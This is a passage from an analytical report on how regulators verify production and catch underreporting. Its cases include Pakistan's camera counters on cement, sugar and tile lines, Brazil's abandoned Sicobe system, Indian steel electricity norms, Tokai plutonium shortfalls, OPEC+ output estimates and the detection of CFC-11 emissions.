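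The calculation can also go wrong when a ship makes several products from the same fish. 100 tonnes of pollock could yield 21 tonnes of fillets and 7 tonnes of roe by the official rates. Converting each product separately and adding the results would give 200 tonnes of pollock. The Coast Guard's release doesn't explain how officials handled this, so outsiders can't check the 1,223-tonne figure.

The Maritime Executive's *Bering Sea Trawler Boarded and Investigated in Pollock-Counting Dispute* (2026) reported on 8 April that nobody had filed charges. Five days later, Alaska Public Media's *American Seafoods disputes Coast Guard seizure of pollock roe near Dutch Harbor* (2026) reported that the investigation was continuing, and no outcome seems to have become public since. The dispute is therefore not evidence that the ship exceeded its quota. The observers' samples from that voyage could help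 settle it, because comparing two scales on the same fish doesn't require a recovery rate.

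## Government counters on factory production lines

Many governments collect taxes on cement, sugar, drinks and tobacco at the factory. A company that makes 10,000 bags of cement and reports 9,500 pays no tax on the other 500. Some tax authorities have put their own counters on production lines so that they don't have to rely on the company's figures.

Counting units for a tax is similar to counting them for a production cap, because the producer gains from a low count. Every missed unit saves the company tax, but a missed unit matters for a cap only if the plant would otherwise reach its limit. A slow check is also more useful for a tax, because the authority can collect unpaid tax later.

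### Cameras on Pakistan's cement lines

Pakistan's tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue (FBR), had long suspected cement makers of under-reporting their output. Its Digital Eye system uses video from the factories' existing cameras to count every 50 kg bag on 220 production lines at 26 plants. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, published the main account of the system. A team from REMIT, the British-funded programme that helped FBR introduce the system, wrote the account.

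The software uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of programs that detect objects in images. A computer at the factory counts the bags, stores the results and sends them to FBR. Installing and running the system costs less than $1,200 per line. Pakistani law already allowed FBR to station officers on production lines, so the cameras didn't require a new legal power.

The REMIT team reports an accuracy of 99% to 99.7% on working lines, better than a person with a hand-held clicker. It got this result partly by adjusting the lighting and camera positions, so the accuracy may not hold if somebody moves a camera. Counters of this kind can also become less accurate when a package changes. The team is assessing its own programme, so an independent recount would be more convincing. The figure also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly missed bags or double counts. If they were all missed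 units, the example plant could make 7,021 to 7,071 units a week before the counter reached its cap of 7,000.

Cement companies can see the count before they file their monthly tax returns, which probably prevents a lot of honest disputes. But a company that keeps its own accurate count could compare the two and learn when the camera misses bags, such as on the night shift. It would learn much less from a monthly total than from a live count.

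### A 6.2% rise in recorded output

Recorded cement output had been falling for years, but in 2025 it was 6.2% higher than in 2024. The REMIT team values the increase at $42 million in extra sales tax, about 150 times the installation cost of $260,000. Cement sales were $3.7 billion in 2024, and taxing 6.2% of that at Pakistan's standard rate of 18% would raise about $41 million. The team therefore seems to have attributed the whole increase to Digital Eye, although it acknowledges there may be other causes.

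Builders may have bought more cement. If real output grew by 4%, better counting would explain only about a third of the increase, or $14 million. That would still be more than 50 times the installation cost, so Digital Eye could be well worth installing even if the headline figure is far too high.

A fairer test would compare factories that had the system with similar factories that didn't. FBR connected the whole industry, which ICTD presents as an advantage because no company feels singled out, but connecting every factory leaves no comparison group. If the plants joined on different dates, researchers could still check whether each plant's reported output jumped when its cameras started operating.

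FBR has since extended Digital Eye to 303 sugar lines, where early estimates show a 50% increase in revenue. This increase is even harder to interpret, because sugar revenue also depends on the harvest and the price, and FBR tightened several other controls on the mills.

### Three cameras in a tile factory

In January 2026, FBR set out a test for companies that want to supply counters to tile factories. FBR's *Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Specifications and Evaluation Criteria for AI-Based Video Analytics Solution* requires cameras at three points on each line:

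| Position | What the camera counts | What the software compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln exit | Single tiles, by product | Later counts |
| Sorting | Tiles by grade, including rejects | Tiles from the kiln |
| Packaging | Sealed cartons, with the number of tiles on each label | Tiles from sorting |

Suppose 10,000 tiles leave the kiln, 400 of them are rejects, and the rest go into cartons of 10. The last camera should count 960 cartons. If somebody removes 300 good tiles after sorting, the camera counts only 930. The software must also raise an alarm if tiles go to an unmonitored area or leave as rejects without a record. Rejects are an obvious way to hide output, because every tile factory has some breakage.

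The tile and carton counters pass the test if they are at least 95% accurate, though FBR prefers 99%. A counter that barely passed could miss 5% of units, and the example plant would then make 7,000/0.95, or about 7,368 units, before its cap stopped the line. That is about 19,200 units over the cap each year, compared with 11,000 for a 3% undercount.

The low pass mark also makes the comparison between cameras less useful. If the carton camera in the tile example reads 5% low, an honest factory will appear to have lost 480 tiles. FBR would have to either investigate honest factories all the time or accept gaps of that size. If it accepted them, a company with an accurate carton camera could remove 480 tiles without raising an alarm.

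The length of the test matters too. A counter that detects only 93% of tiles has a 29% chance of scoring at least 95% in a test with 100 tiles. With 2,000 tiles, it would almost never score that high.

Other requirements deal with lost counts and tampering. The system must store its counts locally during a network failure and add them to the total afterwards. Backup power must last two hours. The system must also raise an alarm if something blocks a camera.

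Each count has to link to the video frame that produced it, with a box around the tile. An auditor can use these links to find double counts and false detections quickly, but not missed tiles.

A company might also lower its taxable count without tampering with a camera. The software has to include a category for product tests and "non-commercial production", and anyone who could put ordinary tiles in that category could leave them out of the count. A production cap should count every unit, whatever its purpose, or limit how many units the plant can exempt.

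### One supplier and sixty days of video

FBR's *Electronic Monitoring of Tiles Production Through Video Analytics* (2026), an order dated 1 April, gave all tile makers until the end of the month to install video analytics systems and named one authorised supplier. FBR's *Expression of Interest*, which sets general terms for suppliers, gives them 90 days to install equipment after a factory orders it, so a factory that ordered at once could still have missed the deadline by two months. With only one supplier, a software fault could also make every factory's count too low.

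The supplier's system must have its own servers, storage and network, and must log every change to its settings or AI model. The log is useful because an update can change how many units a counter misses. The terms also require the software to flag skipped counts, but a camera usually can't detect its own misses. The optional laser or light-beam sensors in the tile specification could help, since they might register a tile that the camera missed.

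The system must keep video for at least 60 days, half as long as US trawlers must keep video of their flow scales. If a company files its January return in mid-February, the system may delete the video from 1 January about two weeks later. FBR would have to choose which hours to audit almost as soon as it received the return.

### Hidden chutes at sugar mills

Sugar mills fill bags from chutes, and a mill can avoid the counters by using a chute that doesn't have one. Raza, in *Pakistan tax authority raids sugar mills in crackdown on alleged tax evasion*, reports what FBR's chairman told a parliamentary committee about seven mills:

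| What FBR says it found | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| A hidden chute and 1,200 tonnes of undeclared sugar | The bags never pass a counter |
| Lines disconnected from digital monitoring, and 150 tonnes of untaxed sugar | The counter adds nothing while the line runs |
| Sugar sent to areas outside the monitoring system | Some bags may never enter the record |
| Bags without tax stamps | A total based on stamps is too low |
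| Incomplete camera coverage and faulty bagging machines | Some bags may pass out of view |
| Discrepancies in bag counts and errors in bagging machines | Could be tampering or an ordinary fault |
| A mill that didn't hand over its video system | Nobody can check the count afterwards |

The 1,200 tonnes would fill 24,000 bags of 50 kg each. These are the tax authority's allegations, and Raza gives no replies from the mills. Few of them involve a camera failing to recognise a bag in view. Raising the software's accuracy from 99% to 99.7% would not have helped with the hidden chute or the disconnected lines. As with accident investigations, though, the list probably leaves out less noticeable undercounts.

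FBR responded by closing the unmonitored routes. On 4 January 2026, its staff sealed two chutes at Safina Sugar Mills because the company hadn't installed the required cameras. According to the Press Information Department's *FBR Seals Two Chutes of Chanar Sugar Mill* (2026), they sealed two more at another mill on 5 January and Safina itself on 6 January.

### Which of the layers are independent?

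FBR (2026) lists the controls on sugar mills as tax stamps, automatic counters at the bag-filling hoppers, video recording, Digital Eye, electronic invoices for sugar leaving the gate, and staff posted at each mill. Several of these controls can fail together, so they may offer less protection than they appear to.

Digital Eye and the video recordings both need a clear view of the bags, so dust or a badly placed camera could spoil both. The hopper counters use a different device but monitor the same chutes. If 5% of a mill's bags leave through a hidden chute, the total from the monitored chutes will be at least 5% too low, however many devices are installed there.

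The exit invoices are more independent because they apply at the gate, which every truck has to pass, whichever chute filled its bags. They fail if the truck leaves without an invoice or if the invoice shows too few bags. The posted staff can look for new chutes and check trucks, but the mill has a reason to bribe them. FBR watches its own staff with cameras and sends senior officers on visits, which helps only if those officers aren't open to bribes too.

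Nukta's *Sugar mills in Pakistan ordered to install monitoring systems for tax compliance* quotes industry sources who complain that cameras don't prevent fraud the way stamps do. They have a point, because an inspector can find an unstamped bag in a shop months later, while a camera counts only the bags that pass it. But a mill could put a genuine stamp on a bag and leave it out of the reported total. Comparing the number of stamps used with the camera's count would reveal this, so the two work better together. FBR also ordered cement makers to put a unique stamp on every bag from 1 November.

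### Lines that nobody counted

FBR introduced its stamp and monitoring system in 2021 for tobacco, sugar, cement and fertiliser. Baloch, in a critical commentary on the programme, reports that later surveys found many more production lines than FBR had planned for:

| Industry | Lines in the plan | Lines found | Share the plan would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 150 | 211 | 71% |
| Sugar | 160 | 300 | 53% |
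| Fertiliser | 50 | 79 | 63% |

By mid-2024, according to a parliamentary inquiry that Baloch cites, 55% of production capacity in the four industries was still unmonitored. If 55% of the example plant's output bypassed its counter, the plant could run at full speed and record only 4,725 of its 10,500 units, so the cap would never take effect. Unmonitored lines can cause a far larger undercount than a camera that misses one bag in a hundred.

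Coverage seems to have improved a lot since then. ICTD's figures of 220 cement lines and 303 sugar lines are slightly higher than the survey's totals, which suggests that FBR has now connected nearly every line it knows about. But the cement figures still differ by nine lines, and a hidden chute wouldn't appear in either source. Baloch also notes that cigarette makers in Azad Jammu and Kashmir, a self-governing region with lower taxes, sold into Pakistan without ever joining the system.

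By February 2026, FBR had also invited bids for systems to monitor tyres, steel and day-old chicks. Baloch worries that FBR will repeat its earlier mistakes, partly because the tenders don't explain how the counts will lead to audits or enforcement.

### Brazil's expensive beverage counters

Brazil tried government counters earlier and gave them up. Its tax agency, the Receita Federal, introduced a system called Sicobe in 2008 to count beer, soft drinks and bottled water as factories filled the containers. The national mint was responsible for it, but a private company, SICPA, supplied and ran the equipment. In 2014, Sicobe covered 283 plants.

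*Mandado de Segurança 40.235* (Zanin, 2025), a Supreme Court opinion, describes a 2015 finance ministry review that recommended closing Sicobe. The review put the system's 2014 cost at R$1.4 billion, or about R$5 million per plant (roughly $2 million at the time). Digital Eye is much cheaper, although the comparison is a little unfair because Sicobe also printed a security mark on each package.

Brazil's metrology institute, Inmetro, found that people could forge the marks and that a product could get a mark without being counted. The second flaw is especially bad, because a shop inspector would see a valid mark on an uncounted bottle. Staff also had to enter the container size by hand whenever a line switched sizes. If they left the setting at 350 ml while the line filled 600 ml bottles, the system would record the right number of bottles but 42% too little liquid.

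The review also concluded that any extra tax revenue did not cover the cost of the system in any year. It compared revenue before and after the counters arrived, so it had the same problem as Pakistan's 6.2% figure, because sales could have changed for other reasons. It added that R$1.4 billion could pay for about 4,300 tax auditors, and that auditors recovered an average of R$53 million each in 2014. At that rate, the additional auditors would bring in R$228 billion a year, which isn't believable, because the existing auditors presumably already handle many of the best cases.

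Sicobe's fee of three centavos per counted package was one sensible incentive, because whoever received it earned more from a high count. The government repaid manufacturers through tax credits, so they had no reason to avoid the fee, though they could still gain by avoiding the tax. But the people running the counters also had a financial reason to defend an expensive system.

The Receita ended the requirement in December 2016. In an earlier order in the same case, *Medida Cautelar em Mandado de Segurança 40.235*, Zanin (2025) explains that the Receita relied instead on "Bloco K", a digital record of production and stock that each company files itself. Officials can compare these records with invoices, but a company that sells drinks off the books can leave those sales out of both.

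### The fight over Sicobe

A 2015 Brazilian law still required beverage makers to install production counters. In 2023, the federal audit court ordered the tax agency, the Receita, to restore the Sicobe counter system within 60 days, and it rejected two appeals in 2024. inside.beer's *Brazil* (2025) reports that Supreme Court Justice Cristiano Zanin suspended the order in April 2025 and voted in October to make the suspension permanent. He argued that the law let the tax agency decide when the requirement should apply.

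Another justice, Luiz Fux, disagreed. Macia (2026) reports in *Fux critica Receita por ampliar fiscalização do Pix e relaxar controle* that he thought closing Sicobe might have contributed to tax evasion and counterfeit drinks, a sensitive subject after a series of methanol poisonings. But those poisonings mainly involved spirits, which Sicobe didn't cover, and a counter in a legal bottling plant can't detect drinks from an illegal one. His argument about tax evasion is stronger. The government replied that the system was obsolete and insecure, and that restoring it would cost R$1.8 billion a year in tax credits. At three centavos per package, that would pay for counting 60 billion packages a year.

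A third justice, Flávio Dino, later proposed a compromise. According to Veja's *A sugestão de Flávio Dino em julgamento sobre sistema de controle*, he thought the audit court was right to demand counters but wrong to insist on Sicobe. He would give the government six months to present a new system, or Congress the same time to reconsider the law. Alexandre de Moraes had already sided with Zanin, and the case was still open. For almost ten years, the tax agency has not required the counters that Brazilian law requires.

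### India's tax on machines

India has taxed some factories without counting what they make. Pan masala, a chewing mixture made with areca nut, comes in small, cheap pouches that are easy to sell off the books. From 2008, manufacturers paid duty on the number of pouches each packing machine was assumed to make in a month. A new national sales tax replaced this arrangement in 2017.

In December 2025, India's parliament returned to the idea with the Health Security se National Security Cess Act. Pan masala makers now pay a monthly levy based on the top speed of each machine and the weight of the pouches, regardless of how much the machine produces. New rules for chewing tobacco also base the duty on packing machines.

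A regulator could similarly enforce a production cap by approving only lines that are physically unable to exceed it. For a cap of 7,000 units a week, the line's top speed would have to be at most about 41.7 units an hour. The cap wouldn't depend on a counter, which can overflow or miss units that touch each other.

The regulator would still need to know how many machines the plant has and how fast they can run. A plant that declared ten identical machines and hid an eleventh could make 10% more than the limit. If someone changed a motor setting so that the example line ran at 50 units an hour, the line could make 1,400 extra units a week. Machines are easier to count than pouches because they are large and rarely moved, but a company can bring in another one after the inspector leaves. Indian courts have had to decide whether high electricity use is sufficient evidence of such hidden production.

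A speed limit would also make the plant less flexible. With its present line and an accurate counter, the example plant could lose two days to a breakdown and still make its 7,000 units in the other five. A line limited to 1,000 units a day would make only 5,000 that week.

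## Energy, feedstock, shipping and emission checks in use

Where producers gain from underreporting, officials and scientists have tried to estimate true output from other evidence. They have used the electricity bills of Indian steelworks, the plutonium fed into Japanese nuclear plants, the movements of oil tankers and the amount of a banned gas in the air. All these checks found large discrepancies, but establishing whether hidden production had caused them was much harder.

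### Electricity bills at Indian steel works

Many small Indian steel works melt scrap and sponge iron (a porous iron made from ore) in electric furnaces and cast the metal into ingots. They used to pay excise duty on their output, so leaving ingots out of the books saved tax. Officials looked for missing ingots by dividing a works' electricity use by a norm, the number of kilowatt-hours that a tonne ought to take:

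hidden output = electricity used / norm − recorded output

The norm usually came from N. K. Batra of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, who gave 555 to 754 kWh per tonne for scrap and 815 to 1,046 for sponge iron. Venus Alloy had recorded 31,523 tonnes of ingots over five years. According to CESTAT's *Commissioner Of Customs vs M/S. Venus Alloy Pvt. Ltd* (2012), a ruling by India's customs and excise appeal tribunal, officials used the top of Batra's range and calculated that the company had enough electricity to make 43,286 tonnes. If that estimate was right, the books left out 27% of true output.

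But Batra's norm was only one of several. Patel (2017), in *Ms Stan Commodities Private Limited Thr ... vs Union Of India And Ors*, a High Court judgment, quotes a list of norms from different reports. Applied to Venus Alloy's electricity, about 45.3 million kWh, they give very different answers:

| Norm | kWh per tonne | Implied output | Hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra, lowest | 555 | 81,600 tonnes | 50,100 tonnes |
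| Furnace industry association, highest | 820 | 55,200 tonnes | 23,700 tonnes |
| Batra, highest | 1,046 | 43,300 tonnes | 11,800 tonnes |
| National steel institute | 1,427 | 31,700 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Steel ministry committee | 1,800 | 25,200 tonnes | None |

Venus Alloy replied that much of its electricity never reached the furnace. Its cooling equipment drew 225 kWh an hour even when the furnace was off, or about 9.9 million kWh over five years. Under the officials' norm, that would count as 9,400 tonnes of steel. An engineer certified that all such uses and losses took 35% of the electricity, which left 934 kWh per tonne for the furnace, within Batra's range.

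CESTAT ruled for the company, relying on its earlier decision in R.A. Castings. In that case it had refused to infer hidden output from electricity use alone, because officials had not run tests in the factories concerned and consumption varied even between two batches on the same day. It wanted direct evidence, such as unrecorded raw materials, trucks leaving the factory or payments from buyers. Electricity use could support such evidence but not replace it. The Allahabad High Court upheld that decision in *Commissioner Of Central Excise v. R.a. Castings Private Limited* (2010), and the Supreme Court rejected a further appeal.

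### Testing the furnace itself

Patel told officials to stop using Batra's figures against a company unless they first measured how much electricity its own factory used to make one tonne of steel or 1,000 units of another product. One tonne is only a third of a batch in Venus Alloy's furnace, so the test could miss the electricity used between batches.

Even so, an on-site test can greatly reduce the uncertainty. In CESTAT's *Manoj Maheshwari versus Commissioner of Central Excise*, Batra's norms implied that Shree Steel Castings had left 1,138 to 5,786 tonnes out of its books. The tax department's representative said that officials had also measured 1,088 kWh per tonne in a test at the works, against an average of 1,150 in the records. The same arithmetic with the test result gives only about 650 unrecorded tonnes, a little over 5% of output. But a company gains by wasting electricity during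 such a test, because a higher norm makes its later output look smaller. A plant controller could do the same if it could detect when engineers were calibrating the energy check.

Officials also estimated Shree Steel's output from the alloys it added to the steel. For the main period in dispute, they estimated hidden output at 29,302 tonnes based on electricity and 22,946 tonnes based on alloys. These estimates roughly agree, but an inefficient works could produce the same pattern without hiding any output. If a tenth of its ingots are defective and go back into the furnace, it uses more electricity, and probably more alloy, for each good tonne. The two sides also used different alloy norms. One official estimate assumed 8 kg of silico-manganese per tonne of steel, while the company cited a technical institute's figure of 11.78 kg, which would lower the estimated output by about a third.

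A company can win such a case without having kept honest books. *Kamal Kumar Bhuwalka Versus C.C.E.-Bangalore-I* (CESTAT, 2019) was a dispute over about 33,000 tonnes of ingots. Under an earlier tax scheme, the company had claimed to need only 500 kWh per tonne. Its lawyer conceded that the rolling mill that received all its ingots had settled allegations of undeclared sales. But the company won because a survey by the national steel institute had found 19 of 42 furnaces using more than 1,500 kWh per tonne, and officials had shown no unrecorded spending or shipments.

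The tribunal CESTAT decided *Chennai-Iii vs Umashankar Alloys Pvt Ltd* (2026) about 14 years after the production in question. Officials had taken a norm of 798 kWh per tonne from one month's spreadsheet and applied it to nearly two years of production. The company said its old furnace needed about 1,250. Officials also had files from pen drives that they said recorded the hidden output, but the tribunal refused to consider the printouts because they lacked the certificate of authenticity that the law requires. A regulator that expects to rely on a plant's digital logs should therefore settle in advance how to prove that nobody has altered them.

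These rulings set a high standard of proof because they were about tax demands and penalties. Someone enforcing a production cap could reasonably act on weaker evidence. For example, a suspicious electricity bill may be enough to justify sending an inspector to count units for a day.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

The conversion factor in a feedstock check is simpler when inspectors want to count the feedstock itself. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, inspectors could compare the plutonium that went in with the plutonium that came out as fuel. By 1994, about 70 kg had not come out. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, wanted the plant shut down and said the amount was enough for nine bombs.

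According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, the operator's officials said the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the powder through built-in gloves. That would be about 4 kg per box on average. A spokesman admitted the operator had never expected so much to stick. The Nuclear Control Institute still called the plutonium "presently unaccounted for", while officials insisted they knew where it was and had verified the amount.

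Both sides had a point. Plutonium left as residue in a sealed box hasn't been stolen, but estimates of its amount can be wrong, and someone who had removed a few kilograms could blame the residue for the shortfall. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, a Dr. Takagi thought diversion to weapons unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect it if inspectors couldn't establish exactly where the plutonium was. North Korea, then under suspicion itself, used the case to accuse the IAEA of bias. Its statement, which IAEA (1994) circulated, also mentions the agency's reply that it had already known about the build-up.

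The way to resolve such a dispute is to measure the residue. CNIC's *Data*, a citizens' group's summary of Japan's plutonium stocks, gives a later example. In 2004, staff added 11.8 kg of "material unaccounted for" to the accounts, after suitable instruments became available to measure it and they had discussed it with the IAEA. Most of it was plutonium that had stuck to equipment in glove boxes during fuel production. The correction covered far less than the 70 kg reported ten years earlier.

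The size of a discrepancy can help test an explanation for it. If 1% of the example plant's feedstock stuck inside its machines, the feedstock check would falsely indicate about 70 hidden units a week. After a year, the machines would have to contain 7.3 tonnes of residue, which an inspector could easily look for. Residue can also hide production later. If workers scraped out 432 kg and fed it back into the line, the plant could make 216 units without drawing on its feedstock store.

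### A shortfall of 206 kg next door

A separate plant at Tokai, which extracted plutonium from spent fuel, had a larger shortfall. Dawn reported in January 2003 that the plant had produced 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. The shortfall was 2.9% of the expected total, about the same share as the example plant's undercount. The expected total was itself an estimate of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained.

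The Japan Times (2003) gave the government's revised explanation a few months later:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Most of the shortfall therefore had an ordinary cause, but the unexplained part was still enough for about seven bombs. A factory could draw up a similar list for its feedstock, with entries for waste, spillage, evaporation and residue. Each entry should be measured separately. If the accountants put whatever is missing under "waste", the balance will always close and the check will never reveal a discrepancy.

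### Estimating what oil producers pump

OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, sets production quotas for its members. A member that exceeds its quota benefits from underreporting its output, so the group judges compliance by estimates from outside agencies and consultancies, known as "secondary sources", instead of members' own figures. Much of the information behind such estimates comes from tracking tankers. Oil & Gas 360 describes a Bloomberg survey that combines ship-tracking data with information from officials and estimates from three consultancies.

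Tankers show what a country exports. To get its production, analysts have to add what it used at home and what it put into storage:

production = exports + domestic use + increase in stocks

Domestic use can change quickly. Oil & Gas 360 describes a summer when a large exporter, evidently Saudi Arabia, cut its shipments by 9%, or about 550,000 barrels a day, to 5.61 million. Shipments often fall at that time of year because the country burns more oil for air conditioning. An analyst who looked only at tankers could mistake this seasonal drop for a cut in production.

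Storage causes similar errors. If a country puts 10 million barrels into tanks in a month, its exports understate its production by about 330,000 barrels a day. If it later exports that oil over a month, its exports overstate production by the same amount. Some tanks have roofs that float on the oil, so the shadows in satellite images show how full they are, but satellite images don't show oil in underground caverns.

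Some shippers also disguise their cargoes. A ship can switch off the transponder that reports its position, or transfer its oil to another ship at sea, and the new owner can give the oil a false origin. A very large tanker holds about 2 million barrels, so missing one a month lowers the estimate by about 67,000 barrels a day. Even undisguised cargoes can be hard to assign to a country. Kazakhstan sends most of its oil by pipeline to a Russian port, and trackers have to decide how much of each shipload from there is Kazakh.

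### Quotas and estimates in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OPEC+ began to reverse earlier production cuts. Petroleum Economist later estimated that the group had added only 160,000 barrels a day to the market, although it had pledged nearly 960,000. The gap isn't evidence of false reports, because the pledge was a plan rather than a report of actual output. Some countries had little spare capacity. Others may already have been pumping more than their old quotas, in which case the higher quotas only permitted what they were already producing.

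Output above quota can grow large even when everyone knows about it. Members that exceed their quotas are supposed to make up for it by producing less later. According to Energy Market Price (2026), Kazakhstan, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Oman promised in January to cut a total of 829,000 barrels a day by June. Kazakhstan's share was 669,000, up from 131,000 in an earlier plan. That is about 40% of the June target of 1.6 million barrels a day in Enerdata's *OPEC+ approves 188 kb/d output hike amid UAE departure* (2026).

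A fall in output doesn't always mean that a producer has decided to comply. *OPEC's discipline sets tone for 2026* (ul-Haq and Hickin, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan met its quota in December 2025, but involuntarily. Because war had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the UAE's output fell from 3.47 million barrels a day in February 2026 to 1.91 million in March, according to estimates published by S&P Global (2026). The UAE then left OPEC. The Moscow Times' *OPEC+ Hikes Oil Production Quotas Without Mentioning UAE Exit* (2026) reports that seven of the remaining countries raised their combined quota by 188,000 barrels a day for June.

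That change is small compared with the errors in oil statistics. In 2025, Petroleum Economist reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA) could not account for 1.47 million barrels a day in its figures for world supply and demand. The magazine noted that these "missing barrels" often turn out to be unrecorded consumption. A worldwide balance can't show whether one country has exceeded its quota by 50,000 barrels a day.

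OPEC+ also chooses the outside sources used to check its production. After reports that it planned to drop the IEA's monthly report as a secondary source, the IEA said it would publish its monthly update on the group's production. Anyone could then compare that update with the sources OPEC+ had kept. A regulator could require similar publication under a production cap, so that a plant's operator can't quietly replace a check whose results it dislikes.

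### A banned gas that stopped declining on schedule

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, phased out its production. By the early 2010s, countries reported making almost none. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but Dialogue Earth explains that these leaks should have declined gradually.

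Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions from the amount of gas in the air:

emissions = change in the atmospheric stock + breakdown

Suppose, in round numbers, that 100,000 tonnes of the gas break down in a year and the stock falls by 45,000 tonnes. Emissions that year must be the difference, 55,000 tonnes. Some years later, less gas remains, so 90,000 tonnes break down, but the stock falls by only 22,500 tonnes. Emissions must have risen to 67,500 tonnes. If the assumed rate of breakdown is 5% too high, both estimates are too high by roughly 5,000 tonnes, but the rise between them hardly changes.

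Something similar happened with CFC-11. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported this in 2018 and concluded that emissions had risen, which suggested that somebody was making the gas again. They had to consider whether a change in air circulation could explain the slowdown instead, since winds carry the gas up to where sunlight breaks it down. It took several years of data to tell the two explanations apart.

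A worldwide average can't show where a gas comes from, so scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record higher concentrations when the wind blows from a source. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby combined these readings with computer models of the wind and traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The rest had no known source because too few stations covered the other regions. *CIRES and NOAA research shows banned CFC emissions came from three regions* (Symonds, 2022) reports that a later investigation attributed the rise to three regions of Asia.

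Emissions began to fall again shortly after the scientists' warning in 2018, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on production and that the concentration resumed its earlier decline. The timing suggests that exposure worked, although it can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the crackdown.

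Estimating production from emissions is much less certain, because foam traps most of the gas and releases it over decades. If making the foam released a quarter of the gas, 10,000 tonnes of extra emissions would mean 40,000 tonnes of production, but if it released half, they would mean 20,000. The foam made during those years will keep leaking, so some future emissions will come from production that has already stopped. Several developed regions have had higher emissions than expected since they ended production, with no evidence of secret factories. The treaty's members have begun to expand the network of stations, which should make the next unexplained rise easier to locate.

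### Chinese chimneys from above

Satellites can check individual factories more directly if the factories are large enough. In 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power stations, which already had monitors in their chimneys. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements. The monitors showed a fall in pollution, but the satellite data did not confirm it in the regions with the toughest new limits.

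False readings are one possible reason, since a power station under a strict limit gains from a monitor that reads low. But the two instruments also measure different things. A chimney monitor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide at one point, while a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in a column of air many kilometres across, including pollution from nearby factories. Clouds and wind also affect the satellite's reading.

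A power station could lower the chimney reading without falsifying data. If air leaking into the duct before the monitor increases the gas flow by 10%, the concentration falls by about 9%, but the same weight of sulphur dioxide leaves the chimney. Officials need the gas flow as well as the concentration to calculate total emissions. If the chimney reading disagrees with the satellite, they therefore have good reason to inspect the chimney, but only weak evidence of how much any one station emitted.

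### Which checks could stop the line in time?

The checks differ most in speed and in how precisely they can locate a problem. The error sizes in this table are rough judgements based on the cases, not tested limits.

| Check | Delay | Error it could reveal | Could it name the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at a steel works | Bills arrive monthly, but Venus Alloy's case covered five years | Perhaps 5 to 10% after tests on site, far more with a borrowed norm | Yes |
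| Plutonium balance at Tokai | Years to decades | About 1 to 3% of throughput | Yes, sometimes down to the glove box |
| Tanker tracking | Weeks | Hundreds of thousands of barrels a day for a large exporter | The country, and often the port |
| CFC-11 in the air | About five years | Thousands of tonnes a year | Only the region |
| Satellite against chimney monitors | Months or longer | Large changes in emissions | Only large or isolated plants |

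Most of the delay came from how people used the measurements. An electricity meter can send a reading every minute, and a scale can weigh feedstock before it enters the line. An automated plant could act on both measurements during production.

An electricity meter can back up the rule that stops the line when the motor runs but the counter sends no pulses. At full speed, the example plant uses about 310 kWh an hour. If the meter shows that much but the count hasn't moved for an hour, the cap logic can stop the line after about 63 uncounted units. The threshold has to be well above the plant's idle consumption, or cooling equipment like Venus Alloy's will trigger a stop. This check would still miss a 3% undercount.

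Feedstock offers stronger protection because the plant needs it before it can make anything. Suppose a locked hopper releases at most 14,000 kg in any seven days. The line would then run out of material at about 7,000 units, even if the production counter failed completely. The plant could still exceed the cap by using less feedstock per unit, by bringing in material through another door or by saving up residue. The hopper's scale could also read low, so somebody should compare its total with the supplier's delivery weights.

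A limit at the gate takes effect later, once the goods are made. Guards or an automatic barrier could hold back any truck that would bring the week's shipments above 7,000 units. This stops production only when storage runs out. If the plant runs at full speed and ships only 1,000 units a day, a warehouse with room for 2,000 more units fills up in four days, and then the line has to stop, much as the UAE's output fell when its tankers couldn't leave. That may be good enough for a cap on sales, but it is too late for a product that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

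Outside air measurements would almost never come in time to stop a production line, because the gas must first escape, spread and become distinguishable from gas from other sources. But they require no access to the plant and can reveal production at an undeclared site. Checks on electricity, feedstock and shipments can reveal production only if inspectors already know where the factory is.
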